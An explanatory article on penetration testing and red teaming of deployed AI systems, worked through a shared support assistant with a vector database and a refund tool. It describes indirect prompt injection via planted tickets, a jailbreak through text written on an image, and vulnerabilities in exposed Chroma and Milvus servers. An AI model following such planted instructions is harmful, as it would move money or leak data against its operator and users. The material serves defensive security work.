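# Red teaming and penetration testing of deployed AI systems, including vector databases and APIs

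## What is being tested, and what do penetration tests and red-team exercises do?

Penetration testing and red teaming check the security of a computer system by attacking it with its owner's permission. In a penetration test, the testers look for weaknesses across an agreed scope and exploit them to find out how far an attacker could get. In a red-team exercise, they imitate a real attacker by pursuing a stated harmful goal through any route the owner permits. The term "red team" was popularised by American military simulations during the Cold War, in which a red team played the enemy and a blue team the home side. Cybersecurity adopted the term, and AI developers then borrowed it, according to *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean*, an article from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

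A deployed AI system is a model in use, together with its instructions, data stores, APIs (the interfaces through which programs send each other requests), serving software and connected tools, so testing the model alone covers only part of the system. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) cites studies of real vulnerabilities that suggest defenders do best to consider the whole attack surface, including software, networks and storage.

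### An example: one support assistant, two customers

For example, suppose a software company, the operator, runs a support assistant for two business customers, online shops A and B. The shops are tenants, meaning that they share one system but their data must stay separate. Each shop has a wiki written by its staff and a queue of support tickets that any shopper can open. The assistant uses this material to answer shoppers. It can also send email and issue refunds, which makes it an agent, a model that chooses and carries out actions through tools over several steps.

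The work starts before anyone asks a question. Ingestion, the process that prepares documents for search, reads the wiki pages and tickets and cuts them into passages, or chunks. For each chunk it computes an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning. It then writes the text, the numbers and some labels (which shop, which source) to a vector database, which stores embeddings and returns those closest to a query. Ingestion trusts whatever the wiki and the ticket queue contain. So a shopper needs no break-in to put words into the database, because opening a ticket is enough. An attacker might also attach a malformed file, since the programs that read PDF and Office files are ordinary software with ordinary flaws, as OWASP's *AI security testing* points out. (OWASP is a non-profit that publishes guidance on application security.)

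Now a shopper at A writes that her kettle arrived broken and asks for her money back.

1. **The API receives the question.** It comes with a login token that identifies the shopper and the shop, and the operator keeps a log of the conversation. Every later component relies on the API's word about who is asking. An attacker controls the wording of the question and can also alter the raw request, including fields that a browser would normally fill in.

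2. **The assistant searches.** An embedding model turns the question into numbers. The operator hosts this small model on its own inference server, the software that loads a model and answers requests to it. The vector database then returns the closest chunks, subject to a metadata filter, a condition on the stored labels that here admits only chunks from A. The database trusts the assistant's software to send the right filter. Someone who could change the filter, or reach the database without going through the assistant, might read B's material.

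3. **The software assembles a prompt.** It joins the operator's instructions (the system prompt), the retrieved chunks and the shopper's question into one text. This is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG: fetching relevant passages from a store and adding them to the model's input before it answers. The operator can correct an answer by correcting a wiki page, without retraining anything. Whoever wrote a retrieved chunk has now written part of the prompt.

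4. **The LLM gateway forwards the prompt.** A gateway passes an organisation's requests to model providers and holds the keys for them. It may also log whole prompts, in which case it stores tickets from both shops in one place. The operator trusts the provider with that text. An attacker inside the gateway could read the logs or run up bills with the keys.

5. **The model replies.** The reply may be text for the shopper or a request to use a tool, such as a refund of £40 to a given order. The operator's software carries out the request with the operator's own payment credentials. The payment service trusts those credentials and has no view of why the model asked. An attacker can work on this step through the text that the model reads, or send a request straight to the refund tool and see whether it checks anything.

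### How the search picks a passage

Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Treat each pair of numbers as an arrow drawn from the origin. Cosine similarity, a common measure of closeness, is the cosine of the angle between two arrows:

cosine similarity of a and b = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂) ÷ (length of a × length of b)

The length of an arrow is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. A result of 1 means the arrows point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles. Suppose the kettle question has the embedding (4, 3), whose length is 5.

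| Chunk | Embedding | Calculation | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's refund policy | (6, 8) | (24 + 24) ÷ (5 × 10) | 0.96 |
| A's page on password resets | (0, 5) | (0 + 15) ÷ (5 × 5) | 0.60 |
| A's note on staff parking | (−3, 4) | (−12 + 12) ÷ (5 × 5) | 0.00 |
| B's refund policy | (5, 5) | (20 + 15) ÷ (5 × 7.07) | 0.99 |

The search ranks A's chunks correctly, with the refund policy first and the parking note last, but the best match overall belongs to B. Cosine similarity measures how close texts are in meaning, regardless of who owns them, so two shops with similar policies will have chunks with similar embeddings. In this design, only the metadata filter keeps B's page out of an answer to A's shopper, so testers check retrieval permissions separately from the model's behaviour.

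### Prompt injection, and why the model has no firm boundary

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct when the attacker is the user, such as a shopper who tells the assistant that the refund limit no longer applies. It is indirect when the text arrives in a document or a tool's output. For example, someone could open a ticket at shop A containing instructions meant for the assistant. Weeks later, another shopper asks about refunds, the search returns the ticket, and the model reads it alongside the operator's instructions. The attacker need not be online then, and NIST notes that the person harmed is often the innocent user. NIST uses "jailbreak" more narrowly, for a user's attempt to get around restrictions on what a model will output.

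Attackers' aims also vary. NIST sorts them into disrupting availability, violating integrity, compromising privacy and enabling misuse. In the example, a ticket could send the assistant into a long, pointless task, a refund could go to the wrong person, B's tickets could leak, and a shopper could use the assistant to produce material the operator forbids.

The weakness comes from step 3. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) writes this step as F(p‖d), where the model F receives the developer's prompt p and the data d as one joined string. The model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from everything before it. It has no separate mechanism for executing p while only consulting d. The developer can put markers around the data, but the markers are also text, and the model may not give them the intended weight.

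NIST calls prompt injection similar to SQL injection, in which a website pastes a visitor's input into a database command and part of the input runs as a command. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, thinks the comparison is dangerous because SQL injection has a cure. Parameterised queries send the command and the values to the database separately, so the database can never interpret a value as a command. Current language models offer no equivalent. He prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a privileged program that a less privileged party tricks into using its powers, and he thinks a language model will always be open to that trick to some degree.

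Whether "always" is justified is debatable. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026), a preprint, claims to prove mathematically that perfect prevention is impossible in models that represent instructions and data in the same space without an enforced separation between them. The result might not apply to a different architecture, and attacks could become rare even if perfect prevention is impossible. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) treats better separation as an open research direction, with candidates such as typed regions of the input and external policy engines that decide which content may authorise an action. It regards delimiters and role labels as useful but not as a hard boundary.

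According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), even cleanly separating instructions from data would leave a gap, because false data can do harm without containing an instruction. For example, if a ticket falsely states that a £40 kettle cost £400, the model may copy that figure into its refund request.

It is sensible for defenders to assume that someone has already fooled the model. NIST describes designing systems on the assumption that the model will produce malicious output if malicious people can reach it, and David C likewise puts most weight on safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do. A test of the example system therefore needs to establish whether an attacker can steer the model and what the refund tool does with a request from a steered model. If the tool itself checks the amount against the order record, it will reject the false £400.

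### Four kinds of test

A **vulnerability scan** is the most mechanical kind of test. NIST's *Vulnerability Scanning* entry describes it as a technique for identifying hosts (computers on a network), their attributes and their associated vulnerabilities. According to NIST's *vulnerability scanner* entry, a scanner looks for known flaws, chiefly those with a CVE, the public identifier of a known software vulnerability. A scan can reveal that the gateway runs an outdated release, but not what an attacker could do with that.

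In a **penetration test**, people try to "circumvent or defeat the security features of a system", usually under specific constraints. This definition, in NIST's *penetration testing* entry, comes from its catalogue of security controls. An older definition in the same entry adds that most penetration tests look for combinations of vulnerabilities that give more access than any single one. In the example system, a stranger's ticket is harmless if the assistant can only answer questions, and a refund tool without a limit is less worrying if only trained staff can use it. If the assistant reads the ticket and can also use the tool, it might pay out money. According to the catalogue's section on penetration tests, reproduced on the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CA-8* page, they go beyond automated scanning and require demonstrable skill.

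Unlike a penetration test, a **red-team exercise** assesses the security capability of the whole organisation, including its people. NIST's *red team exercise* entry defines it as a simulated adversarial attempt, under real-world conditions, to compromise an organisation's missions or business processes. The corresponding control, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *CA-8(2) Red Team Exercises*, allows social engineering (deceiving staff) and requires the exercise to follow rules of engagement, the written limits on what testers may touch, do and keep.

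**Model evaluation** comes from a different tradition, that of measurement. It fits the definition of "model testing" in NIST's (2025) report on the ARIA 0.1 pilot programme, which is evaluating an AI application's capabilities with a pre-defined set of prompts. One application in the pilot was supposed to discuss television series without giving away the plot, and the fixed prompts included a request for a summary that stopped at a certain episode. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduced draft guidance in January 2026, treats automated benchmarks as one of several types of evaluation and says they cannot meet every objective.

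Applied to the support assistant, the four would look like this.

| Test | What the testers do | What a finding might look like |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability scan | Run a scanner over the servers behind the vector database, gateway and inference server, and match software versions against known CVEs | The gateway runs a release with a published flaw |
| Penetration test | Within an agreed scope, log in as a shopper at A, try to retrieve B's chunks, plant harmless test text in a ticket, and send requests directly to the refund tool | Text in a ticket leads to a refund, with the steps to reproduce it |
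| Red-team exercise | Take the goal "obtain a refund that nobody owes us" and choose a route: a ticket, a stolen wiki password, a phone call to support staff | The team got the money, and nobody acted on the alerts |
| Model evaluation | Send the model a fixed set of prompts, some with embedded instructions, and score the replies | The model followed the embedded instructions in a measured share of attempts |

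*Offensive Security for AI Systems* (Harguess and Ward, 2025) presents the first three as a progression from broad scanning through focused exploitation to a full simulation of an attacker. Harguess and Ward work at Fire Mountain Labs, an AI security firm, so they stand to gain from demand for such work, but they take the progression from conventional security, where it is established. Their main addition at the scanning stage is an inventory of the AI components, including models, datasets and libraries, so that testers know what there is to scan.

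### What people mean by "AI red teaming"

The industry uses the term "AI red teaming" for several of these activities. At the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2023, thousands of people took part in a "red team" contest against eight language models, mostly using prompts to try to elicit bad behaviour. Soon afterwards, CSET reported that some experts thought this was more like stress testing software than traditional red teaming.

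NIST's own publications also use "red teaming" in different senses. NIST's entry for *artificial intelligence red-teaming* covers any structured effort to find flaws in an AI system, often in a controlled environment and together with the developers, which is broad enough to include a penetration test. In the ARIA pilot, the term meant human testers who used adversarial prompts to break an application's guardrails, for example by getting the television assistant to reveal plot twists. Both senses differ from what NIST calls a red team exercise, which is a simulated attack on an organisation.

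The trade press tends towards the narrow sense. An article in SC Media says that success in AI red teaming, unlike in standard penetration testing, means manipulating outputs or extracting training data, not gaining system privileges. That describes a chatbot fairly well but fits the support assistant badly, because a manipulated output there can be a refund. NIST's taxonomy also warns that attackers may use prompts to manipulate an agent's tools and possibly compromise the systems behind it. OWASP's guidance describes AI security testing as a part of AI red teaming and leaves conventional penetration testing to other resources, but it also gives a layered scope for penetration tests of agents that runs from the model's reasoning to the API gateway.

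Some researchers think the narrow usage weakens red teaming. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, argue that the practice concentrates on flaws in individual models and overlooks problems that emerge from interactions between models, users and their surroundings. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) proposes treating AI red teaming as a specialised branch of cyber red teaming, so that AI specialists also examine the non-AI components and security teams learn how models fail. Both are position papers that rely more on argument than on trials comparing different kinds of team. In the example system, though, a team that only typed into the chat window would never learn whether the vector database accepts connections from strangers. An operator who buys an "AI red team" does better to agree on the components in scope, the goal and the permitted routes than to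 rely on the name.

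## How does testing a deployed system differ from testing a model before release?

Before releasing a model, its developer tests what people could get it to do. Nobody knows yet which documents the model will read or which tools it will control, so the testers look for general faults, such as helping with a crime or obeying instructions hidden in a document. The operator of a deployed system tests more narrowly for what an attacker could reach through that system's configuration, data and permissions.

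OpenAI has run external red teaming for its major releases since the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022, according to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025). It describes the work in system cards, the documents that accompany a release. The aims of such tests vary with the tester. CSET's *How to Improve AI Red Teaming* notes that a company with a commercial product may care mainly about false or banned content, and a national security body about harm to society. Neither aim would lead a tester to check whether shoppers at one store can read another store's support tickets.

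| | Model before release | Deployed system |
|---|---|---|
| Object | The model, perhaps with the developer's own filters | The model with one operator's instructions, documents, APIs, serving software and tools |
| Attacker | Anyone who might misuse the model, usually by typing prompts | People with a particular foothold, such as a shopper at A, a wiki author or a stranger on the internet |
| Access | Prompts, plus any internal access the developer grants | The accounts and network routes those people could obtain, plus anything the operator discloses |
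| Environment | A controlled setting, often with invented data | The live service or a close copy, with its actual permissions |
| Outcome | A forbidden reply or a dangerous ability | Private data read, money moved or a service stopped |

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) describes a test aimed at the model alone. The testers send a service one prompt, record one reply and start over. They try each prompt in its plain form and then in versions altered to get past the safeguards, and compare the results to measure how much the alterations help. They do not see the weights, system prompts or filters. The benchmark leaves out attacks that take several turns, need privileged access or exploit the surrounding infrastructure.

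Those exclusions leave out most of what could go wrong at the two shops, including planted tickets, a faulty metadata filter and direct requests to the refund tool.

The benchmark covers services that people can already use, so a model-level test can take place after release. An operator can also attack a full copy of the support assistant a week before launch. Whether the testers are working with the operator's own configuration matters more than when they run the test.

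The same model fault can also have very different consequences in different systems. Suppose a pre-release test finds that the model obeys instructions hidden in a document in 2 of every 100 attempts. If the assistant only answers questions, each success produces a bad answer. If it can issue refunds through a tool that checks nothing, an attacker who submits 200 tickets containing hidden instructions can expect about four improper refunds. If the tool compares every request with the order record and rejects any that don't match, the expected number of improper refunds falls to zero.

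In a simple chatbot, a leaked system prompt mostly damages the operator's reputation, according to Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026), which draws on a year of tests against deployed agents. A leak from an agent may reveal the names of its tools and when it asks a person for approval. Many of the most damaging attacks in those tests depended on such details, which the testers often got just by asking.

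Microsoft's team also lists failures that model-level evaluation alone will not reveal. One is session context contamination, in which an attacker supplies information early in a long session that biases the agent's actions several steps later, though no single step looks wrong. A benchmark that resets after each reply misses this because the effect appears only in later steps.

### What can change after a test

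A system can pass a test in March and fail it in June even if the operator has not chosen a new model. The following six kinds of change could invalidate an earlier test result for the support assistant.

| Change | What the testers found | How the result lapses |
|---|---|---|
| System instructions | The assistant sent every refund above £50 to a member of staff | Someone adds a line about being generous to loyal customers, and the model accepts a shopper's claim to be one |
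| Documents | The kettle question brought up A's refund policy | A new ticket matches the question better and takes the policy's place |
| Tools | A planted ticket could cause only a wrong answer | The operator connects an email tool, and the same ticket can now send a shopper's details to an outsider |
| Permissions | A's shoppers could retrieve only A's chunks | The operator widens the filter for a joint help desk, and by mistake the change also applies to shoppers |
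| Library versions | A malformed PDF did no damage during ingestion | An update installs a version of the PDF reader with a new flaw |
| Provider's model version | The model ignored nearly all instructions in tickets | The provider points the same model name at a newer version, which follows planted instructions more readily |

Documents change constantly without anyone deciding to alter the system. In the earlier arithmetic, the kettle question had the embedding (4, 3) and A's refund policy scored 0.96. Suppose a shopper opens a ticket with the embedding (7, 5). Its similarity to the question is (28 + 15) ÷ (5 × 8.60), or 1.00 after rounding. If the software passes only the closest chunk to the model, the ticket replaces the refund policy in the prompt, so a tester who repeats the old question word for word is testing the model on a different input.

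There is some experimental evidence that the effect of system instructions depends on the model. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) reports 220,000 evaluations of how well 11 models recognised phishing messages under 10 prompt strategies. The same permission in the prompt raised the false alarm rate by 2.6 percentage points in one model and by 65 in another. The sizes may not carry over to a task as different as issuing refunds, but the result suggests that an operator who changes only the model or only the prompt can't rely on the earlier test.

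An agent's tools can change in ways that a list of software versions would not show. The agent decides when and how to use each tool by reading a plain-language description of it. A supplier, or someone who has broken into the supplier's systems, can redirect the agent by rewriting that description, without changing any program file. Microsoft therefore advises operators to treat tool descriptions as code, lock their versions and monitor them for changes.

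### Microsoft's account of 100 products

In January 2025, Microsoft's AI Red Team published a paper on its tests of 100 generative AI products, carried out in 80 operations since 2021. According to SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products*, apps and features made up 45% of the products, models 24%, plugins 16% and copilots (assistants built into other software) 15%. About three quarters of the products were therefore more than a model alone.

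The team describes each attack under five headings: the system, the actor, the methods used, the weakness that made the attack possible, and the impact. The actor can be an attacker or an ordinary user who is harmed without intending an attack.

One system that used generative AI to process videos ran an outdated version of FFmpeg, a widely used program for handling video. An attacker who could upload a file could exploit this weakness with a malicious video and possibly gain access to internal resources and higher privileges. Because the attack did not require the model to misbehave, preventing it would have taken a newer version of FFmpeg rather than a better model.

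In another case, the testers examined a model that accepts images as well as text. They wrote malicious instructions on a picture, and the model gave advice on identity theft that it would otherwise have refused. Here the weakness was in the model, so other products that let users upload pictures to it might share the problem.

From these and other cases the team drew eight lessons.

1. Testers should start from what the system can do and where people will use it. A model that summarises medical records needs different tests from one that writes stories.
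2. Attackers seldom need advanced mathematics. They are more likely to use simple prompts than to optimise an attack against the model's internals, and some have got past AI phishing detectors by stretching a brand's logo.
3. Red teaming differs from safety benchmarking because testers can look for harms that no benchmark covers yet. The team's example joined a language model to speech software to automate a scam.
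4. Automation helps testers cover more ground. Microsoft offers its own open-source tool, PyRIT, for this.
5. People remain essential, since judging some harms takes specialist knowledge, familiarity with a culture or emotional intelligence.
6. Harmful content is harder to measure than a conventional security flaw, partly because nobody fully understands why certain prompts produce it and partly because people disagree about what counts.
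7. Language models bring new security weaknesses and can make existing ones worse. The FFmpeg case belongs here.
8. The work never ends. Repeated rounds of attack and repair can make a successful attack more expensive, but they can't rule one out.

Microsoft's account is good evidence that a kind of flaw exists, even though it comes from a single company, and one confirmed FFmpeg case is enough to show that testing the model doesn't cover the product. The account is poor evidence of how common each flaw is, because its percentages describe which products the team tested, not how often it broke in. Microsoft also chose which products to examine and which cases to publish, and it sells AI products and security services.

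Outside researchers have found something similar in Microsoft's Copilot. OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) cites attacks they presented at the Black Hat security conference in 2024, which mostly exploited weak search permissions to expose sensitive data and did not depend on a flaw in the model. Microsoft has since set up an alliance with universities and outside researchers. *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (Siva Kumar, 2026) presents it as a way to identify emerging risks and improve testing. The alliance should widen the range of testers, although it is still Microsoft's programme.

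### Does AI red teaming neglect the system?

In July 2025, Majumdar and colleagues criticized when companies start red teaming as well as what they choose to attack. They see red teaming as a way to question a plan, so they think a company that brings in a red team only after building the product has already lost much of the benefit. Failures can start at any of seven stages: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. They propose "macro-level" red teaming across all seven stages and "micro-level" red teaming of the model itself, with the findings of each guiding the other.

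At the macro level, the team would first ask whether the support assistant needs to issue refunds at all. If staff could do it just as well, removing the tool would eliminate a whole family of attacks. No amount of prompting would have led testers to that answer. At the design stage, the team might ask why two competing shops share a database. At retirement, it would ask what happens to B's chunks, and to the copies in backups, when B closes its account.

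Majumdar and colleagues also expect systems to drift as conditions become less like those the model was trained in. They write that many organisations track basic technical measures but miss gradual changes in behaviour. A test on launch day can't detect these changes.

Wang, Knight and colleagues (2025), in *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety*, similarly want researchers to prioritise testing against clear product safety specifications over abstract ethical principles. They work at Scale AI, whose *Rethink Red Teaming* concludes that testers should work inside actual products. Scale AI sells evaluation services, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion. The law firm ZwillGen doesn't obviously have the same interest, but its *When Red-Teaming Agentic AI, the System Can Help Red-Team Itself* (2026) also finds prompt testing useful but insufficient for agents that hold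 credentials and act across connected systems. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds, in its discussion of systems with several agents, that behaviour which is safe in simple, controlled settings often fails in more complex ones.

It is less clear how well the complaint fits current practice. About three quarters of the products in Microsoft's account were applications, plugins or copilots, so at least one large team was already testing more than the model. The complaint may fit published research and public contests better than the work of in-house teams, most of which outsiders never see.

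The proposal is also very broad. It covers everything from the business case to the destruction of backups, so it overlaps with ordinary risk management, and an operator with two weeks of testers' time will have to leave most of it out. Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge that it would be hard to coordinate, that the tools to support it do not yet exist, and that methods from conventional security might not transfer to systems that behave probabilistically.

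### Why test the model on its own?

Model-level tests are easy to set up and repeat. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes the usual automated arrangement, in which one model writes attacks, the target answers, and a third model judges the answers. Testers don't need to copy the shops' database or find a time when a failed payment would do no harm. A developer can run thousands of attempts overnight and repeat them after each change to the model.

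Pre-release tests can also help an operator choose between models, provided testers send the same prompts to each model under the same conditions. A penetration test of one shop's assistant reveals little about anyone else's. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) shows that an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which an attack works, also depends on who or what judges success, the attack's settings and the model's configuration. Two published rates may differ for any of these reasons.

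The most important argument, I think it is fair to say on the evidence of the image case, concerns shared flaws.

If a model follows instructions written in an image, every operator whose system accepts images has the same weakness. Few of them could retrain the model to remove it, but one fix by the developer may protect them all. Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge that failures can transfer between models and systems. They suggest a reporting service with tags, so that Meta, for example, could subscribe to every report about its Llama 3.3 model.

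OWASP recommends using model-level findings to decide what to try on the whole system. Some of those findings will turn out to be harmless there. For example, a model may write an image link whose address contains private text, which the chat window would send to an attacker's server when it fetches the image. Software that cleans web addresses before the window displays them reduces this risk, as does better control of the model's output. Only a test of the combined system can establish how much risk remains.

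OWASP also warns against reading too much into automated scores. A model may pass most of a tool's tests but fail others, and it may fail some only because they were designed for a different model, so people still have to check the results.

### OWASP's four areas, and which need a live service

The Guide divides the work into four areas, with a checklist for each. The third area is called "infrastructure assessment" in OWASP's summary and "system evaluation" in the checklists.

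| Area | What testers examine | At the support assistant | Does it need the live service? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model evaluation | Jailbreaks, bias, harmful content, leaks of training data, the origin of the model file | Ask the bare model for forbidden advice | No |
| Implementation | System prompt, filters, document store, access controls | Plant a harmless marked ticket and see whether it changes an answer | No, if a copy has the same configuration |
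| System | Serving software, suppliers' components, execution of model output as code, spending limits, alerts | Check whether a stranger can connect to the vector database | Partly |
| Runtime | Staff who trust the system too much, deception of staff, hand-offs between people and agents, gaps in monitoring | See whether staff question a doubtful refund that the assistant recommends | Largely |

The last column is a judgement about the checklists and isn't part of the Guide. Testing a copy of the system can reveal an outdated gateway or code that runs a model's output without checking it. It can't prove that the live firewall blocks strangers, the live payment key has the intended limits, or an alert reaches someone at two in the morning. Runtime testing depends even more on the deployment, because it concerns how staff behave when they are busy and believe the refunds are real. A rehearsal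 with the same staff would give some idea of this, but they may take more care if they know it is a rehearsal.

The boundaries between the areas are loose. Rate limits appear in the implementation, system and runtime checklists, and recovering a system prompt appears under model evaluation even though the operator usually writes that prompt. An operator who gives each area to a different team therefore needs to decide who tests the shared items. The Guide is introductory, and OWASP's *AI Red Teaming & Evaluation* page now also lists a more practical Manual.

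Testers can check some parts of the system without going through the model. OWASP suggests that testers checking a content filter may do better to write the harmful examples by hand than to coax them out of the model. Testers can also send a request directly to the refund tool, so they don't first have to find a ticket that fools the model.

A copy also becomes less reliable as the live service changes. If the copy holds 50 invented tickets and the live store holds 50,000 real ones, the same question will probably retrieve different chunks, so the model will answer from a different prompt. Testers who work on a copy need to record its instructions, permissions, software versions and documents so the operator can check how closely they match the live service.

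## Can a stranger or another customer read the vector database?

A vector database is a server that holds customers' text. As with any other database, testers first check who can connect and what each login may read, change or delete. Shoppers normally reach the database only through the support assistant, but a test through the assistant can miss a serious fault, because the database may return one store's tickets in response to another store's shopper and the model may leave them out of its answer.

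OWASP divides a penetration test of a RAG system into five layers.

| Layer | What testers examine | A failure at the support assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Ingestion | Logins for the wiki and ticket queue, programs that read files, documents that trigger requests to internal addresses | A malformed PDF runs code on the import server |
| Indexing | How the software cuts and embeds chunks, who can write to the index, out-of-date entries | A shopper's login can add a chunk without opening a ticket |
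| Retrieval | Permissions on each query, separation of tenants, manipulation of the ranking | A search made for A returns B's refund policy |
| Prompt assembly | How the software labels retrieved text and sets it apart from the operator's instructions | A ticket reaches the model with nothing to mark it as a shopper's words |
| Output | Planted instructions that work, private data in replies, text that does harm when a browser displays it | A reply contains a link that carries private text to an outsider |

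The tests below mostly cover indexing and retrieval, leaving aside what an attacker could plant in the index or recover from stolen embeddings. OWASP attributes many RAG failures to pipeline and configuration faults, such as permissions that don't carry over from the source documents.

### Can a stranger connect?

The first test requires no knowledge of AI. A tester tries to connect to the database from a computer outside the operator's network, without a login, and asks for a list of its collections, the named groups in which it keeps chunks. The connection should fail. If the server returns even a list of names, the database has failed the test, and the tester can confirm the problem by reading one harmless chunk that the operator planted beforehand. The tester then tries again from inside the network, such as from the web server behind the chat window, because an attacker may break into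 that server first.

Default settings can make this failure likely. Chroma, a popular open-source vector database, requires no login unless the operator turns authentication on (UpGuard, 2025). A developer who builds a prototype on a laptop and later moves it to a public server may keep that setting. The search engine Elasticsearch also used to leave authentication out by default, on the principle that the web application should handle it. It changed the default after frequent leaks.

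UpGuard, which sells tools for finding exposed data, surveyed the internet in April 2025 and found 1,170 reachable Chroma databases. It requested the list of collections from each one, then their contents. About 35% (406) returned some data, and the rest returned an authentication error or were empty. Some of the empty databases may also have lacked a login, so the share without one may have been higher than 35%. Most of the 406 seemed to be experiments with little data of their own. One exception appeared to belong to an e-commerce service and contained customer support chats, much like the tickets at our two shops.

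Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues at TrendAI, part of the security company Trend Micro, found more servers in a later survey, *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*. They counted 2,500 exposed Chroma servers on Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected machines, using data from September to mid-December 2025. The most common version dated from January 2025, and the servers were on average about as old as the software they ran, which suggests that most owners installed Chroma once and never updated it.

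To find out what the servers contained, the researchers had a language model on an isolated machine sort a sample of the documents into categories, and they discarded the text at once. Personal information and financial data were among the ten most common categories. No person checked the results, and the model invented categories that the researchers had to map back by hand. They advise taking these findings with "a large pinch of salt".

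These counts don't show growth over time because the surveys counted different things. UpGuard's 406 are databases that returned data, whereas the 2,500 are servers visible from the internet, whether or not they required a login. In July 2025, between the two surveys, Trend Micro (2025) reported more than 200 Chroma servers with no authentication. None of these figures shows what share of all Chroma databases strangers can reach, because an internet scan can't detect the ones on private networks.

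### Other ports on the same server

A server can accept connections on several numbered ports, each for a different program or function. An operator may require a password on the port that handles searches but forget to require one on the port that reports the server's health to monitoring software.

Milvus, another open-source vector database, had this problem in early 2026. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-26190* (2026), an advisory dated 11 February, Milvus opened port 9091 by default for metrics and management, and callers could bypass authentication there in two ways. A debugging function on the port accepted a predictable default token and evaluated expressions the caller supplied. The port also exposed the full REST API, the database's ordinary web interface, without authentication. Anyone who could reach the port could change data and manage other users' credentials, even if the main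 port had a strong password.

Versions 2.5.27 and 2.6.10 fix the flaw, according to the *CVE-2026-26190* entry in OSV, an open database of software vulnerabilities. Wiz's *CVE-2026-26190* repeats the advice to keep the port inside the internal network. That protects against strangers, but an attacker who has taken over another machine on that network could still connect.

Testers list every open port on the machine, from outside and from inside, and compare the list with what the operator expects. They then send each port a harmless read request without logging in. A metrics page that returns only counts and response times is a small leak, but if the same port also returns the names of collections, it is a way into the database.

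### A login check that ran too late

A server that requires a login may still do something dangerous before checking it. *ChromaToast Served Pre-Auth* (Tonglet, 2026) describes such a flaw in Chroma's Python server, CVE-2026-45829, which depends on the order of the steps the server takes to handle a request to create a collection.

1. A stranger sends the request without credentials. The request names an embedding model on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models.
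2. The server reads the settings in the request and downloads the model.
3. One of the settings permits code that comes with the model to run. The server doesn't block the setting, so the stranger's code runs.
4. The server checks the credentials.
5. It rejects the request and returns an error.

From outside, this looks like a failed request, but by then the stranger controls the server process and can read the stored data and any keys and passwords the process can access. Chroma's documentation page marked the function as requiring authentication, so a reviewer who relied on that page would have passed the function.

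Tonglet attributes the flaw to the server loading whatever model the client names, and doing so before checking who the client is. Moving the check first would keep strangers out, but anyone with a login could still make the server load a model of their choice. AKAOMA's *CVE-2026-45833 Vulnerability Analysis & Exploit Details* (2026) covers a related flaw that lets a logged-in user run code by supplying a malicious model.

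Tonglet works for HiddenLayer, which sells AI security products and has an interest in such findings. HiddenLayer says it first wrote to Chroma on 17 February 2026, tried again on 24 February, 5 March and 16 April, and published on 18 May without having received a response. Hadrian, another security firm, says instead that Chroma acknowledged the report in December 2025 and then stopped responding. HiddenLayer's timeline is the better evidence for its own correspondence.

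The flaw first appeared in version 1.0.0, and HiddenLayer found it still unfixed in 1.5.8. Hadrian then found the same code in 1.5.9 and in the development branch. An entry published on 29 June in OSV's *Vulnerability Database* lists no fix. The official record, reproduced in Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-45829* (2026), does not specify a last affected version, so accounts differ because writers tend to name whichever release was newest at the time. It is safest to treat the Python server as vulnerable until Chroma announces a fix in its release notes.

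Tonglet reported in the disclosure that 73% of the Chroma servers he could see through Shodan ran version 1.0.0 or later. CipherWatch's *ChromaDB CVSS 10.0 Pre-Auth RCE CVE-2026-45829* (2026) misreports this as about 73% of Chroma deployments being exposed to the internet, which his search could not have established. Even the original figure probably overstates how many servers this attack would work on, because it doesn't separate the vulnerable server from Chroma's Rust server, which the flaw doesn't affect. Both the standard start command and the official Docker images have used the Rust server since 1.0.0.

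A tester can usually settle this by checking which server and version the operator runs. If doubt remains, the tester can send an unauthenticated request that names a harmless model to an isolated copy of the server, and watch the copy's outgoing traffic. The copy fails the test if it tries to fetch the model before rejecting the request.

### Separate rights to read and to write

The assistant needs to read chunks but never to add or delete them. The import program needs to write, but only for the shop whose documents it is handling. Before testing, the operator and testers can agree on a table like this.

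| Login | A's chunks | B's chunks |
|---|---|---|
| None | No access | No access |
| Assistant, answering a shopper at A | Read | No access |
| Import program for A | Read, add, change, delete | No access |
| Import program for B | No access | Read, add, change, delete |

The testers try every operation with every login, including combinations that should fail. They change and delete only marked chunks so that no real page is lost. UpGuard demonstrated that an attacker with write access to a Chroma database could upload misleading documents, remove correct ones and send users to addresses the attacker controls. If an assistant searches with an administrator's password, anyone who steals that password can do all of this.

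Reading the configuration file isn't enough to establish whether one customer can read another's data, so a tester also has to send requests. HiddenLayer's *RBAC Authorization Bypass* (2026) examines the only role-based permission check that comes with Chroma, which the official documentation also uses in its examples. The operator gives each user a role, and each role a list of actions. The check tests only whether the user's role allows the requested action. It receives the names of the tenant, database and collection but doesn't use them, so a user who is meant to read only one tenant's data can also read another's. A comment in the code notes that the check doesn't support permissions for individual resources.

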